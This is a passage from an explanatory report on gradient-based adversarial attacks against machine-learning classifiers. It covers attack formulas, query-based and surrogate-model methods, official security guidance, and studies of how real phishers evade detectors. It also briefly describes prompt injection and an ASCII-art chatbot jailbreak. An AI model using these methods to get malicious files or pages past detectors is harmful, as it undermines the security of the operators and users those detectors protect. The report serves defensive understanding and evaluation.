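# Securing machine-learning models against gradient-based attacks in development, deployment and maintenance

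## What is a gradient-based attack, and what does an attacker need to carry one out?

A gradient-based attack on a machine-learning model uses derivatives to find small changes to an input that make the model err. In the most familiar cases, an attacker changes the brightness of many pixels in a photograph by amounts too small for a person to see, and a classifier that had labelled the photograph correctly now mislabels it, often with high confidence. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also lists attacks in this family on speech recognition, video, text, malware detection and network traffic.

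Security advice for operators of machine-learning systems includes testing the model, designing it with attackers in mind, encrypting it, restricting access to it, and building a culture of security among staff. Whether each measure stops a gradient-based attack depends largely on where the attacker gets the gradient. The attacker can compute it from the model's weights, estimate it from the model's answers, or take it from another model. A measure that blocks one of these sources may not block the others.

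### Model, weights, loss and gradient

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image or the counts of certain keywords in a PDF file, and returns one or more scores, which a simple rule turns into a label. The architecture defines how the function combines the weights with the input. Together, the weights and architecture determine the output for every possible input, so anyone who has both has the complete model.

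Training sets a model's weights by reducing the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on an example with a known right answer. The training program calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved a little, moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples. The rate at which the loss changes with a weight is a derivative, and the list of these derivatives, one for each weight, is a gradient. An algorithm called backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to compute the whole list in a single backward pass through the model.

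An attacker uses the same method to change the input so that the loss rises, instead of changing the weights to lower it as training does. The weights stay fixed, and backpropagation computes how the loss changes with each feature of the input. This gradient has one entry per pixel or keyword count, and computing it takes as little computation as computing the gradient used in training.

### A classifier with 100 features

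The mechanism is easiest to see in a very small model, such as a logistic classifier with 100 input features. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, then adds the products and a constant to get a score. It labels the input positive if the score is zero or more, and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts the score into a probability. Suppose some weights are +0.1 and the rest are −0.1, and a certain input has a score of +0.5. The classifier labels that input positive, with probability 0.62.

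For a linear score like this one, the gradient with respect to the input is the list of weights. To lower the score, an attacker moves each feature against the sign of its weight, down where the weight is +0.1 and up where it is −0.1. Moving a feature by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so moving a hundred features lowers it by 1.0. The score drops from +0.5 to −0.5 and the probability from 0.62 to 0.38, which flips the label.

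If someone instead moves every feature by 0.1 but chooses each direction by tossing a coin, most of the contributions cancel. The score typically moves by 0.01 × √100 = 0.1, and is as likely to fall as to rise. Flipping the label would require more than 75 of the 100 directions to be right, and the chance of that is less than one in ten million.

The gap grows with the number of features, because the effect of aligned changes is proportional to that number, while the effect of random changes is proportional only to its square root. With 10,000 features the ratio is 100 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that if the weights have average size m and the input has n features, changing each feature by ε can shift the score by ε × m × n. Because an image has so many features, an attacker can shift the score substantially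 with negligible changes to each one. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reports the same contrast between random and adversarial changes in real networks. Strong random noise still left 51% of the images correctly classified, while far smaller adversarial changes left none.

### How the attacks developed

People attacked classifiers long before deep learning. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the first work to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and shortly afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email's wording could get it past a linear filter and leave the message readable. Vassilev and colleagues mention a forerunner from 1988. Biggio and Roli complain that much of the literature dates the field from 2014, when images that fool deep networks caught wide attention.

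In 2013, two groups then independently developed gradient methods that also work on nonlinear models. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) describes one of these methods, with the detection of malicious PDF files as the main application. The classifier gives each file a score g(x) and labels it legitimate if the score is negative. The attacker starts from a malicious file and repeatedly takes a step of fixed length in the direction that lowers g fastest. If a step takes the file further from the original than a maximum distance, the procedure moves it back to the edge of the permitted region. It stops when further steps bring no real gain. The attacker continues past the decision boundary to find a file that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence, because a defender could undo a narrow success by slightly changing the threshold.

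Plain gradient descent can move into parts of the input space where the training data were sparse. The score means little there, and the descent may get stuck before it crosses the decision boundary. To address this, Biggio and colleagues added a term to the objective that pulls the search towards regions dense with legitimate files. The attack then needs more changes to reach the same score, but it is more likely to succeed.

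Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an image that produces a chosen wrong label, rather than fixing a distance and pushing the score as far as possible. As restated in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), the exact problem is very hard to solve, so they minimised a weighted sum of the squared distance from the original image and the loss with respect to the wrong label. They then searched for the weighting that produced the wrong label with the smallest distance. This works reliably, but it requires a computationally intensive optimisation for every image.

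Goodfellow and colleagues cut the cost to one gradient. Their fast gradient sign method is a single formula:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, y its correct label, θ the weights and L the loss. ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, the sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative, and ε is the size of the change to each feature. On the 100-feature classifier, for an input whose correct label is positive, the gradient of the usual logistic loss is −0.38 times the weights. Its signs are opposite to those of the weights, so with ε = 0.1 the formula gives exactly the attack described above, and the loss rises from 0.47 to 0.97. For logistic regression, no other change within the same limit raises the loss more, but for a deep network the formula only approximates the most damaging change.

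Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Altering the images with ε = 0.25, on pixel values between 0 and 1, raised the error rate to 99%. At the same ε, a maxout network, a type of deep network, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change of 0.25 is large, but the researchers justified it on the grounds that the digits are practically black and white, so people can still read them. On an ordinary photograph, ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, was enough to change the label given by a large image classifier.

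One step relies on the gradient at the starting point, and the gradient changes along the way. The obvious remedy is to take many small steps and recompute it each time. The standard version of this is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the centre of their work:

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x_t, y)) )

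The subscript t counts the steps and α is the step size. If a step moves the input outside the permitted region around the original, the projection Π replaces it with the nearest point inside. On the 100-feature classifier with α = 0.025, four steps change every feature by the limit of 0.1. A fifth would increase the change to 0.125, so the projection returns it to 0.1. Taking several steps has no advantage over the single step here, because the gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere.

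Researchers dispute how closely deep networks resemble that linear case. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly, and cited the success of the one-step formula as evidence. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the argument by counting the pieces on the line from an image to its adversarial version. It found many, and the direction of the fast gradient sign method tended to cross more of them than a random direction did, which is hard to reconcile with the linear account. The one-step attack still works, but the finding is a reason to prefer the iterated version.

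Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients will find inputs with much higher loss than projected gradient descent does. When they started projected gradient descent from random points in the permitted region, the loss climbed steadily and soon levelled off. They restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images, and the final losses were close together, without extreme outliers, even though the altered images were far apart. They conceded that isolated points with higher loss may exist where gradient-based methods are unlikely to reach them. They called the attack a "universal first-order adversary", but the evidence comes from two sets of small images and one way of measuring distance, so the term is best read as a working hypothesis.

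In all the formulas so far, the attacker pushes the input away from its correct label and accepts any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance and lowers the loss for that label, which only requires reversing the sign of the gradient step.

### How large a change counts

The ε in these formulas is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker is assumed to make. The size of the change is measured with a norm, so a value of ε is meaningful only once the norm is specified. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* gives attacks for the three norms most common in the literature, and the 100-feature classifier shows how these norms differ.

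| Norm | What it measures | Smallest change that flips the 100-feature classifier |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ (max norm) | The largest change to any one feature | Just over 0.05 |
| L2 | The straight-line distance between the original and altered inputs | Just over 0.5 |
| L0 | The number of features that change | 51 features, if none may move by more than 0.1 |

An attack on the same classifier and input thus needs a budget of 0.05 or 0.5, depending on the norm. Two robustness figures are comparable only if they use the same norm and feature scale.

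The kind of data also limits what an attacker can change. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that pixel values in an 8-bit image run from 0 to 255, so an attack has to clip any value outside that range. In the PDF case, the attacker can only add content to a file, because removing it is not feasible.

The budget is the analyst's assumption, and a real attacker need not keep to it. Biggio and colleagues say that the distance should reflect the effort or cost to the attacker; for a spammer, that might be the number of words to change before the message loses its point. For images, Mądry and colleagues use a small L∞ budget as a stand-in for "looks the same to a person", and leave better measures of similarity to future work. Someone who can put a sticker on a road sign may change a few pixels a great deal, and a guarantee for small L∞ changes does not cover that.

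### What the attacker knows

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The budget covers part of what the attacker can do. How the attacker gets a gradient depends on what they know. An attacker with white-box access has the weights and the architecture, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs.

The term "white-box" is used inconsistently. Vassilev and colleagues define white-box attacks as those with full knowledge of the system, including its training data. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) classifies even attacks that need only a reported score as white-box. The weights and architecture are enough to compute a finished model's gradient, without the training data. Gray-box attacks fall between white-box and black-box, as when an attacker knows the architecture but not the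 weights. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft successor to the 2025 taxonomy, keeps attacker knowledge as one of its organising concepts. According to NIST (2026), the draft concentrates on attacks on agentic systems, in which a model takes actions through other software.

Biggio and Roli doubt that a pure black box, a model about which the attacker knows nothing, exists. Anyone attacking a malware detector knows that it detects malware, and therefore roughly what data it was trained on. The attacker also needs some idea of which features the detector uses. For example, if it analyzes only what a program does when it runs, inserting code that never runs will have no effect. Attackers of image classifiers already know that the features are the pixels.

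### The exact gradient, from the weights

For a small neural network with one hidden layer, Biggio and colleagues write out the derivative of the score with respect to each input feature. Every factor in it is either a weight or can be computed from the weights and the input, so anyone with a copy of the model can calculate the gradient to full precision, as often as they like, on their own computer. This sends no unusual traffic to the deployed system, so its operator could observe nothing until the attacker submits the finished adversarial example.

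Analysts assume that attackers have white-box access because it gives the worst case. This often credits them with more access than real attackers have, but the assumption is accurate for models whose developers publish the weights.

### An estimated gradient, from queries

An attacker without the weights can still measure the gradient. Suppose the 100-feature classifier reports its score. If the attacker raises one feature by 0.01 and the score rises from 0.500 to 0.501, dividing the change by 0.01 gives the derivative, 0.1, which is that feature's weight. If the score falls to 0.499 instead, the weight is −0.1. Repeating this for every feature gives the whole gradient. Vassilev and colleagues call these attacks score-based, and call the general technique zeroth-order optimisation because it estimates derivatives without computing them directly. The attack works equally well if the model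 reports a probability, because the attacker can calculate the score from it.

Many systems return only a label. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* notes that deployed malware detectors often compare the score with a threshold and report only the resulting label. A small change to one feature then usually leaves the output the same. Decision-based attacks therefore work at the boundary between two labels, where small changes do alter the label. The attacker can start with an input that already has the wrong label and move it towards the original input for as long as the label stays wrong. At the boundary, the attacker tries many small random changes and records which label each one produces. The average of the changes that produce the same label points roughly along the gradient. The Boundary Attack, the earliest of these methods, used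 only a random walk along the boundary. A later method, HopSkipJumpAttack, added a better gradient estimate to reduce the number of queries, the main resource these attacks use.

An attacker can flip the small classifier's label even if some of the estimated signs are wrong. With a change of 0.1 per feature, an attacker who has 80 of the 100 signs right and 20 wrong still lowers the score by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, from +0.5 to −0.1, which flips the label. The attack works with any number of correct signs above 75.

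### A borrowed gradient, from a surrogate model

The same tolerance for error lets an attacker compute gradients on a model other than the target. The attacker obtains or trains this substitute, called a surrogate, uses its exact gradients to craft an adversarial example, and sends the example to the target. If the target also makes an error on it, the example is said to have transferred.

From the start, Biggio and colleagues considered an attacker who knows the features and the type of classifier but has neither the trained model nor its training data. This attacker collects similar data, for instance by intercepting network traffic, and trains a surrogate on it. If the attacker can query the target, training the surrogate on the target's labels works better than training it on the true ones, because the surrogate should copy the target's mistakes too. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector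 Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) reports that such an attacker can reliably evade the classifier without precise knowledge of its decision function. Biggio and Roli describe a weaker attacker, who does not know the type of learning algorithm and trains a different type of surrogate. Vassilev and colleagues cite attacks that use several surrogates and send the target no training queries. An attack built on a surrogate may fail against the target, but such attacks often transfer, and one proposed reason is that different models learn similar boundaries.

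In practice, the routes overlap, because an attacker can refine a surrogate using the target's outputs for well-chosen queries. Taken far enough, this becomes model extraction, the rebuilding of a model from its outputs, which gives a black-box attacker something close to the weights.

### Text, and other inputs that come in whole units

An attacker can change pixels by tiny amounts, but a language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and no token lies a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog". An attacker who follows the gradient exactly therefore ends up at a point that corresponds to no text.

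The gradient is still a useful guide. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers, and the loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers. To estimate how much a replacement token would change the loss, the attacker subtracts the old token's list from the new one's, multiplies the difference entry by entry with the gradient, and adds up the products. The estimate is crude because a swap is a large change and a gradient describes small ones, so the attacker uses it only to draw up a shortlist, then runs the model on the candidates, keeps the best one and repeats the process. Biggio and colleagues proposed a similar method for discrete features in general, which searches the feasible neighbours of the current input for the one that helps the attacker most.

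The size of a change is also harder to define for text. Changing one word may reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a complete rewording may preserve it, so the number of changed tokens is a poor measure of whether a reader would notice. Vassilev and colleagues illustrate this with an attack on chatbots that works without a gradient from any source. The attacker draws a forbidden word in ASCII art, a picture made of keyboard characters, and the chatbot gives the harmful answer that it withholds when the word appears in plain letters. The two requests mean the same thing to a human reader.

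An attacker can also use gradients to craft poisoned training data, which spoils a model while it learns. In federated learning, where several parties train one model together without pooling their data, an attacker can reconstruct private training examples from the gradients that participants share. Neither attack alters the input of a finished model.

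## Which practices are recommended, and does the evidence on real attacks justify them?

Official guides to securing machine-learning systems repeatedly recommend five practices: validation and verification, security by design, encryption, access control and a security culture. Most of the reasons they give come from ordinary software security, and few concern gradients. Researchers who looked for criminals using gradient-based attacks could not confirm any cases. Some of the practices are worth having anyway, but others reduce accuracy or require more computing power and are hard to justify unless gradient-based attacks are likely.

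### What the five practices involve

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) covers all five in *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) and in its May 2024 revision, *Machine learning principles*.

Validation checks that a system serves its intended use, and verification checks that it meets its specification. A specification for conventional software can list what each function should return, but no such list exists for most of the inputs a learned model will meet. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance* reports that when NCSC launched the 2022 principles, it warned that a model may face billions of inputs and that verifying its behaviour on all of them can be almost impossible.

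In NCSC's 2022 principles, "validation and verification" mostly means checking training data. NCSC suggests that several people label each item, with an alert where they disagree, and that buyers of ready-made datasets audit a random sample of the labels. These checks catch careless labelling and some poisoned data, but they don't protect against an attacker who computes the gradient of a correctly trained model. To address that attacker, NCSC separately recommends that developers run automated tests against known attack techniques throughout development, using open-source tools such as CleverHans and Azure Counterfit. Because this recommendation is separate, an organisation could follow all the validation and verification advice without testing its model against any attack.

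Security by design means settling security requirements before building a system instead of adding protections afterwards. The 2022 version gives an example relevant to gradient-based attacks. If an operator cannot control what people feed into a model, and a wrong answer would be catastrophic, NCSC suggests making robustness a requirement and meeting it with adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on correctly labelled adversarial examples generated during training. The 2024 version replaces this example with a chat assistant at risk of prompt injection, in which a user types instructions that get the assistant to reveal private data. The remedy is to filter inputs and limit what the assistant can access. The new example suits the systems many organisations now build, but it is less useful to someone designing a malware detector.

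Both versions also treat planning for failure as part of design. NCSC asks designers to work out what would happen if the model's error rate suddenly rose, and how anyone would notice, since the model's own output can't be relied on to reveal it. Fixed rules or human reviewers can then limit the effect of a wrong answer on the rest of the system. These measures reduce the damage from a successful attack but leave all three sources of gradients open.

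NCSC recommends encrypting datasets and models in storage and in transit between machines, together with multi-factor authentication and, where necessary, controls that require two people to act. An attacker who copies an encrypted file of weights but not the key cannot compute a gradient from it. However, the deployed model still answers queries, so the attacker can estimate a gradient from its answers or compute one from a surrogate model.

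To control access during development, NCSC advises giving people only the access their work requires (the principle of least privilege) and logging who opens or changes a model. These measures protect the weights. After release, it advises giving ordinary users only the prediction and reserving detailed outputs for maintainers and developers. If a less trusted user needs numerical values, the operator can round them or supply them more slowly. Operators should also watch for unusually fast or repetitive querying and throttle it. These limits make a gradient harder to estimate, but NCSC acknowledges that some attacks, though technically more difficult, need only the model's final output.

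A security culture means training staff in how attacks work, reviewing security at each stage of a project, giving every dataset and model an owner, and having leaders who support this work with time and money. NCSC recommends it on the grounds that many practitioners do not know the weaknesses of the algorithms they use, and that data-science courses do not always teach security. Culture cannot stop a gradient-based attack by itself, but it affects whether people carry out the other four practices and whether they consider how attackers could use what they publish. For example, a company that announces which open model it fine-tuned tells attackers which surrogate to start from.

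### Guides, standards and law

In 2023, NCSC and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued *US-UK Guidelines for secure AI system development* with partner agencies from other countries. They urge providers to take responsibility for their customers' security outcomes, to be transparent and accountable, and to make security by design a top business priority. A company can't tell from these principles whether to spend its budget on adversarial training or on limiting queries.

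NIST's 2025 taxonomy deals much more directly with the attack itself. In it, Vassilev and colleagues single out three defences against altered inputs: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. Randomised smoothing has the model classify many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. Formal verification uses mathematical methods to prove that no change within a stated budget alters the output. Vassilev and colleagues warn that adversarial training and randomised smoothing reduce accuracy, and that formal verification needs a lot of computation. The draft successor is dated 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December, so its wording may still change. In its abstract, Vassilev, Hamin and their co-authors describe methods for mitigating attacks and for managing their consequences, which is close to NCSC's advice to plan for failure.

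The UK government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI in 2025, and ETSI, a European standards body, built a technical standard on it. NCSC's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, a set of slides, reports that the government's consultation before publication drew 123 responses, of which 80% supported the proposed approach and 11% opposed it. Support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. These figures don't show whether the code stops attacks. The main complaint was a lack of guidance on how to apply the code, and the government responded with an implementation guide.

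The guides also draw on one another. The reading list in the UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* includes NCSC's principles, the 2023 guidelines, US advice on deploying AI systems and Singapore's guidelines on securing them. NCSC's revised principles repeat the 2023 guidelines' three priorities almost word for word and refer readers to an earlier edition of the NIST taxonomy. Agreement among the guides is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each agency had based its advice on its own data.

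Of the instruments considered here, only the EU AI Act makes resistance to adversarial examples a legal duty. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to threats that include adversarial examples, but they can choose which measures to use. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

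### Three kinds of reason

These documents give three kinds of reasons for their recommendations. Some come from experiments in which researchers attacked models with and without a defence and measured the difference. Others come from ordinary software security, where the practice has long protected things other than models. The rest are precautionary, because nobody knows what attackers will do next or how well the available defences will work against them.

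NCSC acknowledges that much of its advice is precautionary. It says it concentrates on pragmatic measures because many research defences may be "imperfect, or untested outside of the research domain". It also says that nobody will ever be able to guarantee complete security.

| Practice | Measured effect on gradient-based attacks | Carry-over from software security | Prudence under uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
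| Validation and verification | Attack tests and formal verification produce measurements or proofs; checks on data and labels do not | Vetting suppliers, auditing what they deliver | Working out what happens if the error rate jumps |
| Security by design | Adversarial training and randomised smoothing | Early changes cost less than a redesign | Rules and human checks around a model that may fail |
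| Encryption | None offered | The main reason: models and data are worth stealing | Stolen details may help someone prepare an attack |
| Access control | Reasoning about how attackers use outputs, without figures | Least privilege, logging | Less detail, or slower answers, for users who need no more |
| Security culture | None offered | The main reason: staff make security decisions whether or not they know it | Training to keep up with new attacks |

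Measured evidence exists for only a few specific techniques, not for the broader practices that include them. For example, adversarial training is effective, but this does not show that the rest of security by design is effective.

A practice with a blank in that column can still be worth adopting. NCSC recommends encrypting models because they are expensive to produce and attractive to thieves, and it says that the ways of protecting them "are not unique to AI or ML". A company would want to encrypt its weights even if adversarial examples did not exist, and doing so also protects against attackers who compute exact gradients.

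The effect of adversarial training on gradient-based attacks is well measured. However, adversarial training takes extra computation and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, and it brings little benefit if nobody submits an adversarial example. Evidence about real attacks therefore matters most when operators are deciding whether to use the defences with the best experimental support.

### What attackers do in practice

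*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) is the most thorough attempt to find out whether real attackers use gradients. The team, which included employees of Meta and the security company Norton, began with the public AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. When they presented the work in February 2023, they said they had found no evidence in the database of a real incident involving gradient computations.

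A database of this kind holds only what somebody noticed and reported, so the researchers examined a security company's records. The company's commercial detector checked screenshots of web pages for phishing, the use of fake pages to steal passwords. Several image classifiers handled separate tasks, such as recognising a logo or finding a login form, and the system combined their results into a confidence score. If the score was inconclusive, a human analyst reviewed the page. In July 2022, the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain for the 40 brand domains that phishers imitated most.

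Two of the researchers searched these screenshots for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had found 100, after reviewing 4,600 screenshots. They discarded the other 4,500 because the pages looked unlike anything in the training data, for instance after a company had changed its logo.

Two people reviewed 4,600 samples that the detector was uncertain about and thought 100 of them, about 2%, might be deliberate evasions. Because these evasions were only suspected and came from uncertain cases, the 2% can't be used to estimate how common evasion is among phishing pages in general.

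The attackers used crude methods. On 25 pages they had changed the styling of the company's name, on 23 the logo was blurry, and on 20 they had cropped part of the image. Others stretched the logo, replaced it, put patterns behind it or removed it. One page had "Passwrd" in place of "Password". Some pages combined several tricks. Many of the tricks stop software from reading text in an image, and phishers had used them for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that an attacker would be sensible to prefer such methods to ones that need more computation, since the simple ones work.

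Attempts to fool face recognition look similar. Vassilev and colleagues cite ID.me, which checks identities for US state agencies and found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification steps in the second half of 2020. People trying to claim unemployment benefits wore masks, held up photographs or videos of someone else, or used deepfakes. In a later case, US prosecutors accused a man of using wigs to get fake driving licences verified. Making a deepfake takes a trained model, but none of these methods requires the gradient of the face-recognition system under attack.

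### Winning without gradients

Phishers might avoid gradients only because they cannot get them. A 2021 competition partly removed that obstacle. The organisers gave contestants ten phishing pages and challenged them to alter the code so that each page looked the same in a browser but evaded seven machine-learning detectors. A page evaded a detector if the detector gave it a probability of phishing below 0.1. Contestants could submit as many pages as they liked and see the probabilities for each one, which are good conditions for estimating a gradient from a model's outputs.

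Four teams beat all seven detectors with all ten pages, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The team with the fewest queries won. It averaged 32 per page, whereas measuring the gradient of even the 100-feature classifier, one feature at a time, takes 100 queries for a single input. The winners relied on their knowledge of how web pages work, as did the third-place team, which was one person working alone.

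However, the rules encouraged this by ranking teams with equal numbers of evasions by how few queries they had made, which penalised any method that needs many. The winners had planned to train a copy of the detectors and attack the copy, but gave up the plan when they saw how few queries the leader had used. The contest is good evidence that an expert can evade detectors without gradients, but weaker evidence about how criminals would attack, since they aren't ranked by the number of queries they make.

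The contest results also show that the number of queries is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes. The third-placed contestant needed almost twice as many queries as the winners but finished on day 12. The winners, a team of two, finished on day 42, partly because they waited to see how others were doing. The fourth team's 9,982 queries probably took little human effort, because a program seems to have sent them. Charging for queries or limiting their number hinders the automated attack much more than the expert one.

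Large platforms add obstacles that the contest left out. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers of defence that Facebook used against spam. The first looked for automation, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for abnormal behaviour, such as posting too fast. Only the fourth examined the content, and the deep networks that researchers usually attack were most useful there.

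That arrangement makes it very difficult to estimate a gradient, because doing so takes many queries and the automation layer blocks rapid repetition. If Facebook rejects a post, the spammer does not learn which layer was responsible, and the same post may lead to a ban one time and nothing visible the next. The arrangement is less effective against an attacker who computes gradients on a surrogate model and sends only the finished post, but the attacker's account still has to pass the other layers. This description comes partly from a Meta employee and includes no figures on how much spam got through, so it is better evidence of how the defences operated than of how effective they were.

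Gradient-based attacks may be even harder to carry out against network intrusion detection, which looks for attacks in a network's traffic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives three reasons why they are impractical there: outsiders do not have the detector's gradients, they cannot query it, and the features of network traffic constrain one another, so an attacker cannot change them freely. Simple changes made blindly are more practical because they require neither knowledge of the model nor access to it. The first two reasons mean that an attacker cannot compute or estimate the detector's gradient, but the attacker could still use the gradient of a surrogate model. Another reason for caution is that the conclusion supports the paper's own argument that most defences against these attacks are not worth their drawbacks in this field.

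### The gap between research and practice

If attackers behave like this, much of the research on defences has addressed a different kind of attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues read all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, that the four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89% considered only deep learning and 63% tested their methods on images, but only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection. One in five experimented on a real system. Although 73% mentioned economic considerations, just three papers gave the cost of an attack or defence in dollars, and none included the cost of people's time.

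Apruzzese and colleagues insist that the individual papers are sound, but there is a problem with the research as a whole. Results for a defence tested mainly on standard sets of small images may not hold for a malware detector, where attackers can add content to a file but cannot adjust every byte. So even when a practice has measured support, an operator has to check whether it was tested on a comparable system.

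*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also questions the usual definition of success. Most research calls a network robust if it correctly classifies a certain percentage of altered test inputs, but it is unclear what that percentage means for a deployed system, whose attackers have other methods available. One paper that Apruzzese and colleagues discuss gives image scaling as an example. An attacker prepares a picture that turns into a different picture when the system shrinks it to the size its model expects. The model labels the shrunken picture correctly, but that label is wrong for the original, so making the model more robust would not prevent the attack.

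*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse and colleagues, 2023) compares what the six most-studied attacks require with how 271 practitioners use machine learning. All six sets of assumptions were applicable in practice, but researchers often gave the attacker access to information that is not frequently available in real settings. White-box attackers are over-represented in research, but the conditions they need do occur, so this verdict is milder than the one the title of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper suggests.

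Other surveys have found that practitioners give these threats low priority. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, explained this by saying that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving an obvious signature, not computing an adversarial example. He also asked why a company should concentrate on this threat when so many more common ones already get past its detectors.

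Berlin's argument supports Sophos's current priorities but gives little reassurance about the long run. If the gradient is the easy part, criminals who already have the rest of the tool could add it with little extra work. They have no reason to do so while blurred logos get past detectors, but they may have one once a company trains its detector to recognise blurred and cropped logos.

### Would anyone notice a gradient-based attack?

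Apruzzese and colleagues do not claim to have shown that attackers never compute gradients. A page that fools a detector looks much the same whether its designer computed gradients or guessed well, and they say the only way to be certain is to ask the attacker. In a 2023 poster, they acknowledged that real attackers may compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)!", and called for research into forensic methods for telling the difference.

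The researchers also drew their sample from pages on which the detector was uncertain, so it was likely to contain clumsy evasions and miss the most successful ones. A phisher who had the detector's gradient, or a good surrogate's, would have no reason to stop at the point of uncertainty. The attack that Biggio and colleagues described in 2013 deliberately continues past the decision boundary until the classifier confidently misclassifies the input. The detector would pass such a page as harmless, and no analyst would see it.

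Attackers who work from the model's weights are even harder to observe, because the operator receives only one altered input among many ordinary ones. Stealing the weights might leave traces in a log, but if the developer published them, there is no theft to trace.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 has not settled whether real attackers use gradients. *A No-Defense Defense* (May 2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection, but it reports no new search and relies on Apruzzese and colleagues, whose data are from 2022. There is newer evidence that such an attack is feasible. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes how researchers used gradients against a file classifier in Gmail's malware defences, but this does not show whether any criminal has done the same.

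Investigators know of many crude evasions and have confirmed no gradient-based ones, but their methods would probably have missed a well-executed gradient-based attack. This evidence supports dealing with crude evasions first, but it does not justify assuming that the probability of a gradient-based attack is close to zero, particularly for a model whose weights anyone can download.

### Gradients as a worst-case test

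Developers have a reason to test with gradient-based attacks even if no criminal ever uses one. Security engineers have long held that a system should not depend on its attackers being ignorant, so many researchers evaluate models against the strongest attacker they can simulate. Among changes to an input up to a given size, following the gradient generally finds harmful ones faster than guessing does. If a serious attempt at a gradient-based attack fails, random changes of the same size will probably fail too.

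The Gmail study gives some support to this. It acknowledges that a real attacker might use fuzzing, which means trying many random variations and keeping whatever works. It models fuzzing as the same procedure as its own attack, except that the attacker picks which changes to try at random instead of using the gradient. In the experiments with the gradient, testing more candidates at each step brought only limited improvement, because the gradient had already pointed to the bytes that mattered. The gradient saves the attacker work, but the weakness is in the classifier, and a patient attacker could also find it by guessing.

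However, a worst-case test covers only changes within its budget, and the phishing pages fall outside the budgets that researchers normally use. Suppose a test allows each pixel to change by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Deleting a black logo from a white page changes the logo's pixels by 1, more than thirty times the limit. A detector could get a perfect score on this test and still miss a phishing page with no logo. To measure robustness against the attackers that Apruzzese and colleagues observed, a test also has to include cropping, blurring, stretching and deletion, which require no gradient.

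Apruzzese and colleagues propose choosing defences by weighing the costs to both attacker and developer. Attackers avoid attacks that cost more than they bring in, and developers should not pay for protection against attacks that are unlikely to happen. They add that a defence can be worthwhile even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. By that standard, limiting queries and the detail of the model's answers can be worthwhile, even though a determined attacker with a surrogate model can get around these limits.

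The same calculation can favour adversarial training when an attacker wants to get a single malicious file past a detector with published weights. That attacker needs to succeed only once, can test attempts in private for as long as necessary, and may gain access to an entire company's network. Spammers on Facebook, by contrast, needed volume, and each post had to get past several layers that gradients would not help them evade.

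## What should be settled before and during training?

A developer can change nearly everything about a machine-learning system before training starts, but later changes cost more. A company that discovers after release that strangers can alter its model's inputs may have to retrain the model at several times the original cost. It helps to make the cheap decisions first, such as what the system does when the model is wrong, because they affect whether the expensive ones are necessary.

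### The threat model

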